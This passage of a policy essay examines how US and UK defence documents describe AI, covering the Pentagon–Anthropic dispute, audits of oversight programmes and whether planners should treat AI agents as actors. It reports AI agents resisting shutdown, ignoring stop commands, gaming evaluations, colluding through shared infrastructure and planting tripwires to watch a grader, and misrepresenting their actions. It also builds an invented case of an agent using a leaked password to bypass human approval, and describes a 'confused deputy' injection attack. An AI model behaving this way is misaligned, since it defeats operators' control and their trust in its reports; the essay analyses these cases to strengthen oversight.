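Officials who write about AI as a possible actor use terms from the AI field. "Alignment", which Hegseth mentioned in January, and "artificial general intelligence", which Congress had put into law the month before, both came into use among AI researchers. In June, the White House required that AI be "steerable", a word that also appears on Anthropic's website, which describes the company as working to build "reliable, interpretable, and steerable AI systems". The word is common enough in the field that the drafters need not have taken it from Anthropic, but they are unlikely to have taken it from military manuals, which mostly used it for antennas and parachutes.

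People and proposals moved into government from outside it. Eric Schmidt went from Google to chairing the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and RAND published its study of AGI five months before the Senate bill for an AGI committee. The bill left out RAND's concern about a system that resists being switched off, so its drafters seem to have adopted the researchers' interest in AGI more readily than their worries about it.

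The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the clearest example of a company affecting the documents, though not in the way the company wanted. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth's January strategy required "any lawful use" language, which made a conflict likely.

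Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from the appeal court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until 27 February to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Claude removed as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most. OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's first move against Anthropic.

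The Pentagon argues that a commander can't depend on software whose maker may object to the mission. Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering American lives for the sake of ideology. Anthropic answers that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. It also says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

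Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its opinions. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) quotes her conclusion that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no articulable basis to believe it would sabotage its model. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with it. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). A week later a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist, and *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration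 as "not entirely aligned" about the company.

On 25 September an appeal court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found it reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.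 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

Katsas described the danger of a system that stops when its operators want it to keep going, which is almost the opposite of loss of control. The White House had already addressed this danger in its June memorandum, in a clause against suppliers who disable AI that troops depend on. The dispute is a likely cause of that clause, because the memorandum came three months after the designation and the clause covers the same subject. The dispute explains much less of the memorandum's requirement for steerable systems, since a supplier's contract has no bearing on whether a model pursues the goals its operators set.

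The fear of suppliers would probably have appeared in the documents eventually, even without the quarrel. In 2019, French officials were already worried about depending on foreign AI companies. Cole and Wilkinson report anxiety in Westminster about an American "kill switch" in British systems, although the British government has had no comparable fight with a supplier.

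## Whether the description changes what armed forces do

Eight weeks after Hegseth demanded "any lawful use" terms from AI suppliers in a January memo, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude from its systems. The wording of a planning document had apparently changed which software an armed force could use, although the decision behind it might have had the same effect without the memo. Hegseth must have wanted suppliers without conditions before anyone drafted the memo, and he could have demanded the same terms by telephone.

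People who think wording influences armed forces argue that budget officers fund whatever a strategy calls a priority, that a machine's official category determines who tests it, and that staff consult the documents to learn whose approval they need. Sceptics reply that ministers and generals decide first, because of wars, costs and politics, and that their staff then write a description to match those decisions. Spending, tests and powers should change after a document appears if wording influences them, and beforehand if the sceptics are right. The sceptics' view also implies that wording with no decision behind it should have little effect.

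The Pentagon's spending mostly supports the sceptics, who doubt that the description changes what armed forces do. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined nine of the department's AI strategies and plans. MeriTalk reported that none fully described the resources and investments that AI would need. Unclassified spending on AI had still been rising since 2016, so the amounts can't have come from the strategies. The Pentagon also launched GenAI.mil in December 2025, a month before Hegseth's strategy listed it as a project.

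The evidence on authority suggests that documents do more than record what everyone has already settled. In late 2024 the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office was overdue with its AI policy and with a plan for carrying out the AI strategy. As a result, the rest of the department had no clear account of what the office was responsible for, and the office and the department's chief information officer were confused about their respective roles.

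### The audit of October 2026

The best evidence on oversight comes from the Pentagon's Responsible AI programme, which is meant to put the 2020 ethical principles into practice. The deputy defence secretary set out six tenets for the programme in May 2021, and a 2022 plan divided them into 64 tasks. In 2024 a Senate committee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to review the programme's results. GAO (2026) published its findings on 14 October as *Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD*.

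The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department: the five armed services, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. They asked each about a single use of AI. The ten cases included automatic target recognition and agentic AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the results of the survey, which ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025:

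| Question about the selected use of AI | Answers |
|---|---|
| Do any of its requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | 4 of 10 said none did |
| Will anyone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | 7 said yes, 3 did not know |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | 6 said yes, 4 said no |

Four offices had no matching requirements, which is the most direct sign that the 2021 wording had not reached the people building systems. Their projects may still have had strict accuracy tests that nobody had linked to a tenet. The three offices that did not know about monitoring are harder to excuse, because people cannot correct a system without watching its outputs.

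The auditors' ten cases are a small sample of the department's AI uses. Officials had counted 378 by February 2026 and thought the real number was probably higher. The auditors did not choose the cases at random, and they warn against generalising from the results. Even in a random sample, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share between about 12 and 74 per cent.

The findings about staff don't depend on the sample. A 2023 memo authorised ten Responsible AI posts in the Pentagon's AI office, including one for an AI ethicist. Officials told the auditors that they had filled three by February 2026 and were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being restructured. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), 29 of the 64 tasks were still unfinished in April. The council that coordinates the programme did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four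 of the ten components said they had run into problems during that time that the council could have helped with. The Marine Corps complained that the programme's tools did not work on classified networks, and the Air Force complained that its suppliers would not show how their models worked.

The auditors recommended that the AI office write down the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting schedule, and that it address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations by email, although its officials had told the auditors that they did not expect to fill the posts. The auditors also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI. One of those dates from December 2023, when GAO found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce.

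The timing supports the sceptics, because the programme was neglected while the good wording was still in place. The council lapsed in late 2024, when Biden was president and his AI memorandum was new, and officials blamed other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved its AI office down a level, with its head reporting to an under secretary instead of the deputy secretary. Hegseth's memo, which put speed ahead of concerns about "imperfect alignment", came five months later.

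The January strategy changed the programme's purpose. Under Hegseth, Responsible AI includes using models free of suppliers' restrictions on lawful military uses. The survey closed in August 2025, so it can't show whether this has changed anyone's testing. But the AI office has since set up a task force to speed adoption, and *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes it as already streamlining work for units such as the 82nd Airborne Division. Seven oversight posts remain empty, so the office fairly clearly puts adoption ahead of oversight.

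### Thirty days and seventeen months

Section 1533 of the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to form a team to write a single framework for assessing its AI models. The framework is due on 1 June 2027, and the assessment of every major AI system on 1 January 2028 (text reproduced in AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*, 2025). Hegseth, however, wants the newest commercial models in use within thirty days of release.

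The act became law on 18 December 2025. The number of full thirty-day periods in *N* days is *N*/30, rounded down:

| From 18 December 2025 until | Days | Full 30-day periods |
|---|---|---|
| Framework due, 1 June 2027 | 530 | 17 |
| Assessments due, 1 January 2028 | 744 | 24 |

Counting from Hegseth's memo of 9 January 2026 instead gives 16 months until the framework is due and 24 until the assessments are. The Pentagon could therefore take seventeen new models in a row from release to use before it had an agreed way of assessing any of them. The practical number is lower, because suppliers don't release a major model every month. A supplier that released one every three months would release five before the framework was due and eight before the assessments were. If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow nearly thirtyfold by the first deadline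 and about a hundredfold by the second.

The armed services have their own testers, so models will still be tested in the meantime. Congress also allowed the team to count assessments by other agencies, which should save time. A long deadline can be reasonable, since Congress has often given agencies too little time, as Basumallik and colleagues point out. But the two timetables overlap. A programme manager in 2026 has a thirty-day target from the defence secretary and no common standard to set against it. By the time a standard exists, the department will have been buying models under that target for well over a year.

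The Pentagon must assess only "major" systems, meaning those that have at least 500 users a year and are connected to an information system whose failure would do serious harm. A personnel database with thousands of users could qualify, but an agent that helps two hundred officers plan air strikes would not, however dangerous its mistakes. Congress also excluded systems that exist only for research and testing. Basumallik and colleagues worry that some of the most powerful systems will have few users and so fall outside the rule.

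Congress described AI as equipment in section 1533, whose stated purpose includes "rapid development or procurement". It asked for four dated steps, with a briefing within thirty days of completing each. Because the thirty days start only when the Pentagon finishes a step, missing a deadline does not require a briefing.

### The steering committee

Congress asked much less of the AI Futures Steering Committee, which must study whether humans can override AI. Its only deliverable is the report due on 31 January 2027. Its co-chairs, the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, are senior but have little time. Basumallik and colleagues expect them to be tempted to send subordinates, who could write an adequate report without addressing the hard disagreements.

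There was no public sign by the end of June that the committee had met, and no meeting has been reported since. The Pentagon doesn't have to announce meetings, so the committee may be working without publicity. If it formed on time in April and met once a quarter, it will have met three or four times before the report is due. If it has not formed, its members have eight weeks left.

The committee is a fair test of whether description alone can change what a department does. Congress put its most forward-looking language about AI into section 1535 but provided no money or staff. If a serious report arrives in January, the language will have had some effect without either.

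### Waivers of the weapons directive

Definitions have the clearest effect where a legal duty depends on them. For example, section 1061 of the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within thirty days of waiving the senior review of an autonomous weapon. The notice must describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last, and may include a secret annex. Congress had already required a briefing within thirty days of any change to the weapons directive, and yearly reports until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys.

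These duties apply only to what the directive covers. If a drone selects its own targets, waiving its review requires a letter to Congress. If software proposes the same targets and an officer approves them in a few seconds, there is no review to waive, so Congress receives no letter. Changing a few words in the definition would therefore change what legislators are told, even if the code stayed the same.

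Basumallik and colleagues also note that the Pentagon has to give a waiver's expected length but need not report an extension, so an urgent exception could last for years after a single notice. They suggest that Congress require an update whenever a waiver outlasts the estimate.

### The 2027 defence bill

Congress may soon write more of the directive's language into law. *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) reported on 23 July that the House had passed its version of the 2027 defence bill by 216 votes to 212. By mid-October only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards passing the bill together with a stopgap to fund the government beyond 11 December. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End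 Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that negotiators might publish a text that weekend, but that a dispute over money for the war with Iran was unresolved. If the bill has not passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January, it lapses, and a Democratic-controlled House will have to start again.

The House and Senate committee drafts differ on autonomous weapons. The House draft would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures for identifying the people who authorise, supervise and end each use of force. The Senate draft is more detailed and repeats the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". It also includes a provision by Senator Mark Kelly to keep humans in authority over lethal force, which O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) discuss in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*.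 But Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) argue in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that the senators' proposals still leave important gaps in protecting civilians.

Putting the directive's phrase about human judgement into a statute would have a practical effect. The Barrier Removal Board that Hegseth created in January can waive requirements unless a statute imposes them. It can therefore waive the human judgement requirement while it appears only in a directive, but could not do so once Congress enacted it. The Senate's draft does not directly address the directive's own waiver for urgent military need, so lawyers would have to work out whether that waiver survived.

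In April Hegseth told Congress to expect a junior command for autonomous warfare. In June the Senate committee's draft proposed a full combatant command under a four-star officer (Novelly 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). In September Hegseth announced a full combatant command. The draft may have changed his mind, or he and the senators may both have been responding to the same drone wars.

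### Britain's rules and Britain's spending

Britain has changed its wording and its spending at different times, which makes it easier to see whether one causes the other. When the Ministry of Defence changed its position on autonomous weapons in June 2022, it did not announce that it was cancelling or retiring any weapon as a result. Judging by the public record, this large change in description did not change the equipment.

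The ministry turned the 2022 policy into orders in November 2024 with a directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer who answers for responsible AI. Project teams must assess the ethical risks of their work, and the riskiest projects need approval from higher up. The directive is closer to the American weapons directive than to a list of principles because it assigns specific duties to particular people, but it covers AI in general, not just weapons.

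About seven months later, the Strategic Defence Review set aside more than £4 billion for autonomous systems. The rules were already in place, and teams spending the money have to follow them. But the rules did not cause the spending, which was much more a response to what drones had done in Ukraine.

In October 2026 Cole and Wilkinson asked for mandatory testing, which suggests that the 2024 orders had not settled the matter. The ministry has promised more policy, so it evidently regards its rules as unfinished. The strongest evidence that the rules had changed anything would be a project that the ministry delayed or dropped because of them, and it has not publicly named one.

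## Whether planners should treat AI as an actor

Under Britain's 2024 directive, each major part of the Ministry of Defence has a senior officer who answers for its AI. That settles whom to blame if an AI agent makes a mistake, but it doesn't help anyone predict what the agent will do. People who argue about whether AI is an actor often confuse the question of whether a machine can bear responsibility, so that it would make sense to blame or punish it, with the question of whether planners should expect it to behave in ways that nobody ordered.

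Whether an AI system might behave unexpectedly and whether it can be held responsible are separate questions. Cavalry officers had to plan for horses that bolted, although a horse can't be held responsible for anything. A clerk who follows the rulebook exactly is predictable, but he is still responsible for every form he stamps.

*Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, a 2025 article from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, helps explain the confusion. AI researchers, who mostly want to know what a system will do, talk about alignment and emergent behaviour, while diplomats, who want to know who will answer for it, talk about accountability and humanitarian law. The two groups rarely use each other's terms, so when one calls AI an actor, the other can easily take it to mean something else.

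The question of responsibility is largely settled. Neither a court nor an army can hold an AI agent to account, and even Nichols, who wants officers to command agents as subordinates, leaves every risk with the commander. The remaining dispute is over whether planners predict AI better when they treat it as an actor, and whether doing so would make people less accountable.

### Expecting what nobody ordered

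*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), joint guidance issued in May 2026 by six cyber security agencies from five allied countries, advises organisations to assume that AI agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. One of the six agencies was the US National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon. Four months earlier Hegseth had asked for agents that could help carry out the kill chain, and an officer would have trouble following both his request and the guidance.

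In one of the agencies' examples, an agent pursues uptime too literally, like the agent that kept postponing radar maintenance, and disables security updates because they require a restart. If a planner treats this agent as equipment and tests only whether it keeps the system running, it will pass. A planner who treats it as an actor will ask what else it could do to get the same result, and is more likely to notice that the updates are disabled.

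The agencies' remedies resemble the controls a bank places on all its cashiers, even though most are honest. Under these remedies, each agent has its own identity and only the access it needs for its task. It can't change its own permissions or alter the logs of what it did, and a person approves any action that is hard to undo. The designers or operators, not the agent, decide when approval is necessary.

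Some AI failures look like disobedience. Paul Scharre's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (CNAS, 2026) mentions a safety researcher at Meta whose AI agent began rapidly deleting her inbox and kept going after she told it to stop. Whether or not the agent was defiant, the practical lesson is that a stop command shouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Scharre also calls AI systems that secretly work against their users a new kind of insider threat.

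How often AI agents work against their operators is disputed. In controlled demonstrations, models with broad goals have manipulated evaluations or resisted shutdown. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) also reports critics' reply that artificial settings and explicit goals may have prompted this behaviour, and that being capable of it doesn't make a model likely to do it in ordinary use. The incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in the summer and autumn weaken this reply a little, since some of those agents reached real systems. The critics may still be right that such behaviour is rare. But armed forces routinely guard against unlikely events, and some safeguards wouldn't hinder an agent's work. For example, an agent that never schemes works just as well if it can't edit its own logs.

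Several agents can also go wrong together when none of them would alone. *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* (Csernatoni, 2026) describes agents in OpenAI's internal security tests that found shared infrastructure, used it to communicate and called their joint effort the "collective". Some planted hidden tripwires to observe a presumed grader, although doing so could end their own run. Others refused to join in. The messages had been visible inside OpenAI since May, but staff understood their importance only after a security alert in July.

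Testing one agent at a time would probably have missed this. A headquarters with 100 agents has 4,950 possible pairs, as well as larger groups. The danger may be greater between opposing agents. The experiments in *AI as Strategist* (2026) suggest that AI agents could trade dozens of strategic moves a day, and that even models aware of the risk of escalation can slide towards conflict. Describing AI as equipment does not account well for this danger, because every agent involved may be working as its makers intended.

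Treating AI as a possible actor also gives officials a reason to write contingency plans. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if it lost control of an AI system, and urged it to have plans ready. RAND runs exercises in which players simulate a meeting of the president's senior security officials and recommend a response to developments in AGI.

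### Whether it excuses the commander

Calling an AI agent an actor lets a commander shift blame to it. Annett and Giordano reject this, insisting that a system's autonomy exempts nobody from responsibility. They hold that responsibility extends from the people who configure the system before a mission to those who review its records afterwards.

Planners can hold people responsible and still treat AI as an actor when they analyse threats. Doing both may even make excuses harder, just as an owner who knows that a dog bites is more to blame when it bites a visitor. Robert Sparrow's argument that nobody is to blame for some of the deaths autonomous weapons cause depends on the commander being unable to foresee them. If the threat analysis lists behaviour that nobody ordered, the commander can't so easily claim to have been surprised. This narrows the gap in responsibility without closing it.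 A commander may know that agents sometimes act oddly without being able to predict what a particular agent will do, and that general knowledge probably wouldn't satisfy a war crimes court.

Some organisations already work this way. The six cyber agencies want each agent to have a distinct identity on the network and organisations to clearly assign responsibility for its errors. TechRadar's *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions* reported in August that the Army was training agents for specialised "work roles" while human commanders decided which risks the machines could handle.

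Csernatoni argues, however, that responsibility may remain formally with people while the practical ability to understand and intervene is scattered among models, operators, companies, cloud providers and public authorities. In *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, Küsters and Conradie make a similar argument about the use of military AI in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. They say armed forces nominally keep a human in the loop, but automation bias, bad incentives and political resistance to accountability undermine the human's role. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics told a Washington hearing in September that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it.

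All this is a stronger argument against the slogan that humans remain responsible than against treating AI as an actor. The person responsible for an agent needs enough control over it, including time to refuse a proposal, access to the logs and a stop that works. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes a looser arrangement for machines that have to act alone. A commander expresses an intent in a form the machine can process, and the machine acts within it, sometimes splitting the task and passing the parts to other machines. That would suit a unit that loses its radio link. But the six agencies warn that operators can't always see long chains of delegation, so the commander might be responsible for machines they didn't know were involved.

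### Trust, fear and single functions

The word "actor" suggests a person, so an officer may trust an agent as they would a lieutenant with the same test results, although the agent's skills are far less even. Csernatoni warns against reading loyalty or fear of death into the agents that gave up their own runs, yet finds the technical explanation more troubling than a human one would be. A system optimising for a good grade can conceal a shortcut without malice. Planners can avoid most of the confusion by describing behaviour ("the agent may send orders outside its limits") rather than motives.

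Trust in a system can also collapse. Scharre recalls that after a Patriot battery's second friendly-fire shootdown in 2003, the US military effectively took the system out of use for the rest of the invasion. A staff that had prepared for odd behaviour might have kept some of the batteries running.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* argues that concern about autonomous military AI may create the political conditions for oversight and international cooperation. That may be true of treaties, but fear is a poor guide for a headquarters, where people could spend their time imagining a rebellion and overlook an ordinary agent with access to too many accounts. Just Security's account of the February 2026 summit on military AI likewise links "miscalibrated measures" to the gap between theories of AI and technical reality.

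Annett and Giordano object mainly that people call a whole system autonomous when only some of its functions are. They want officials to state which functions are autonomous, within what limits, and how those limits will work in operations. They would give fairly wide latitude to software that gathers and classifies intelligence, but would require immediate human evaluation and approval for functions that involve designating or attacking targets. They concede that this may take more time, but expect the delay to improve judgement.

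A list of functions is enough to describe a missile or a drone, and the word "actor" would add little. An AI agent built on a language model is harder to describe this way, because it can do whatever its tools allow and may combine harmless functions in an order that nobody foresaw. For example, an agent that can read a stock table and send messages could use the two together to have a warehouse emptied. Planning staff therefore need the list of functions and some idea of what the agent could do by combining them.

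*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) treats agency as a matter of degree. This fits such systems better than a yes-or-no classification, which would also be hard to agree on. CSIS's *Lost in Definition* points out that people use "agentic" for anything from a simple chat assistant to a system that starts actions by itself.

Four months after making their complaint, Annett and Giordano themselves called AI an actor in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026). They describe the systems on Pentagon networks as "epistemic actors", which influence what counts as valuable data and which options reach a commander. They also want responsibility to stay with the command. These positions are consistent, because AI can influence a decision for which the command remains responsible. The Federation of American Scientists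 asks policymakers to say whether a proposal treats the relevant actor as people, people combined with AI, or AI itself. An epistemic actor belongs in the second category, because it affects decisions through the officer who reads its output.

### What happens to the commander's judgement

AI can change how an army fights without doing anything unexpected. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue that AI erodes what the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and see the decisive point. Officers develop this skill by practising. The paper attributes the erosion to officers deferring to AI recommendations, shared models narrowing the range of ideas in a headquarters, and designers burying political and ethical choices where commanders can't see them.

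In the cited research, people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when the recommendations were wrong. That doesn't by itself show that officers are better off without the software. Suppose the software errs in 5 per cent of cases and officers accept 70 per cent of its errors. Those errors would make 3.5 per cent of their decisions wrong. If the officers would have been wrong 10 per cent of the time unaided, the software has helped. The risk is that an enemy jams the network and the same officers, now out of practice, are wrong 20 per cent of the time.

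The argument depends on how fast judgement decays, which nobody has been able to measure because no officer has yet spent a career with such systems. Some support comes from aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often after finding an increase in manual handling errors. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose similar remedies for military academies, where cadets would write down their reasoning for others to audit, routinely argue against the machine's recommendation, and practise working without it.

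Describing AI as equipment misses this danger because the equipment works. Describing it as a system that may escape control also misses it, since the operators could switch it off at any time. Calling AI an actor helps only a little. Officers who regard it as one voice among several may argue with it, but a colleague who is nearly always right is hard to contradict. *Beyond Linear Planning* welcomes AI agents as active participants in designing operations, but Brittain-Hale and Soldaat would presumably see this as the beginning of the problem.

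### Who says what the risks are

Csernatoni also worries that the companies building the most advanced AI have considerable power to define its risks and set the terms on which others may examine them. Public institutions investigate afterwards, and only as far as the companies share their data. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) similarly argues that the rush to adopt military AI puts life-or-death decisions in the hands of technologists. Armed forces already have their own safety standards. The Pentagon's MIL-STD-882, for example, aims to eliminate hazards where possible and sets thresholds for acceptable risk.

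Much of the vocabulary for AI as an actor came from the AI field, including companies that sell AI. A supplier may gain if customers think its product has a will of its own, because the product then seems powerful and its accidents seem to be nobody's fault. Suppliers' claims therefore need checking, but this incentive is a poor reason to ignore them. Companies have published embarrassing reports about their own models, and the outside evaluator METR investigated the OpenAI incident that alarmed Csernatoni.

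An army can also set its own threshold for acceptable risk, whatever the supplier calls the hazard, and collect its own logs. This will be harder if suppliers won't show how their models work, a problem the Air Force reported to auditors.

### An order that nobody authorised

An invented case shows why it matters to a staff whether AI is described as a tool or an actor. Suppose a brigade on exercise uses an AI agent to keep its vehicles running. The agent is allowed to read stock levels and draft orders for spare parts, but a captain must approve each order. One night, while the captain is asleep and twelve vehicles are off the road, the agent uses a password left in a scheduling tool to send the depot's computer an order for forty parts, including twenty-five reserved for a neighbouring brigade. The depot's software accepts the order, lorries leave at five in the morning, and a sergeant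 notices at six.

| Description | What the staff do next | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI as equipment | Report a fault, switch the agent off, ask the contractor to fix and retest it | The agent may pass every test, because it was doing its job of keeping vehicles running |
| AI as a rival's weapon | Call the cyber team, look for an intruder, warn other units | There may be no intruder, and the agent may get its access back when the search finds none |
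| AI as a delegate | Check what the captain had authorised, tighten the limits, improve supervision | The agent has already gone past one limit, so a stricter one may not hold |
| AI as a system that may escape control | Cancel the password at the depot, stop the lorries, search for other unapproved orders | The cause may be a careless set-up, and the brigade may lose a useful agent for weeks |

Looking for an intruder would be reasonable. The six agencies describe a procurement agent with too much access. An attacker uses it, through a minor connected tool, to change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent carried out the actions. The agencies call this pattern a "confused deputy". The brigade's depot would likewise have a valid order with a valid password, whoever or whatever was behind it.

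At six in the morning the staff can act without knowing which description is correct, because cancelling the password, stopping the lorries and copying the logs to a machine the agent can't reach are sensible in all four cases. But only staff who think the agent may escape control are sure to do these things first. Staff who begin with a fault report might leave the password working until the contractor's office opens.

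The logs may then show the cause. An instruction hidden in a supplier's message would point to an intruder, while a loosely worded rule about urgent repairs would point to the captain's orders. If the agent had tried several passwords until one worked, it had found a way round a restriction, and the staff would need to check whether it had done so elsewhere. They shouldn't rely on the agent's own account, because the agencies warn that agents can misrepresent what they have done.

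The agent can't be held responsible for the missing parts under any of the four descriptions. Whoever left the password in the scheduling tool is responsible for doing so, and the commander is responsible for letting the agent run overnight without supervision. If an intruder planted the order, the intruder is guilty as well, but leaving the password there was still a mistake.
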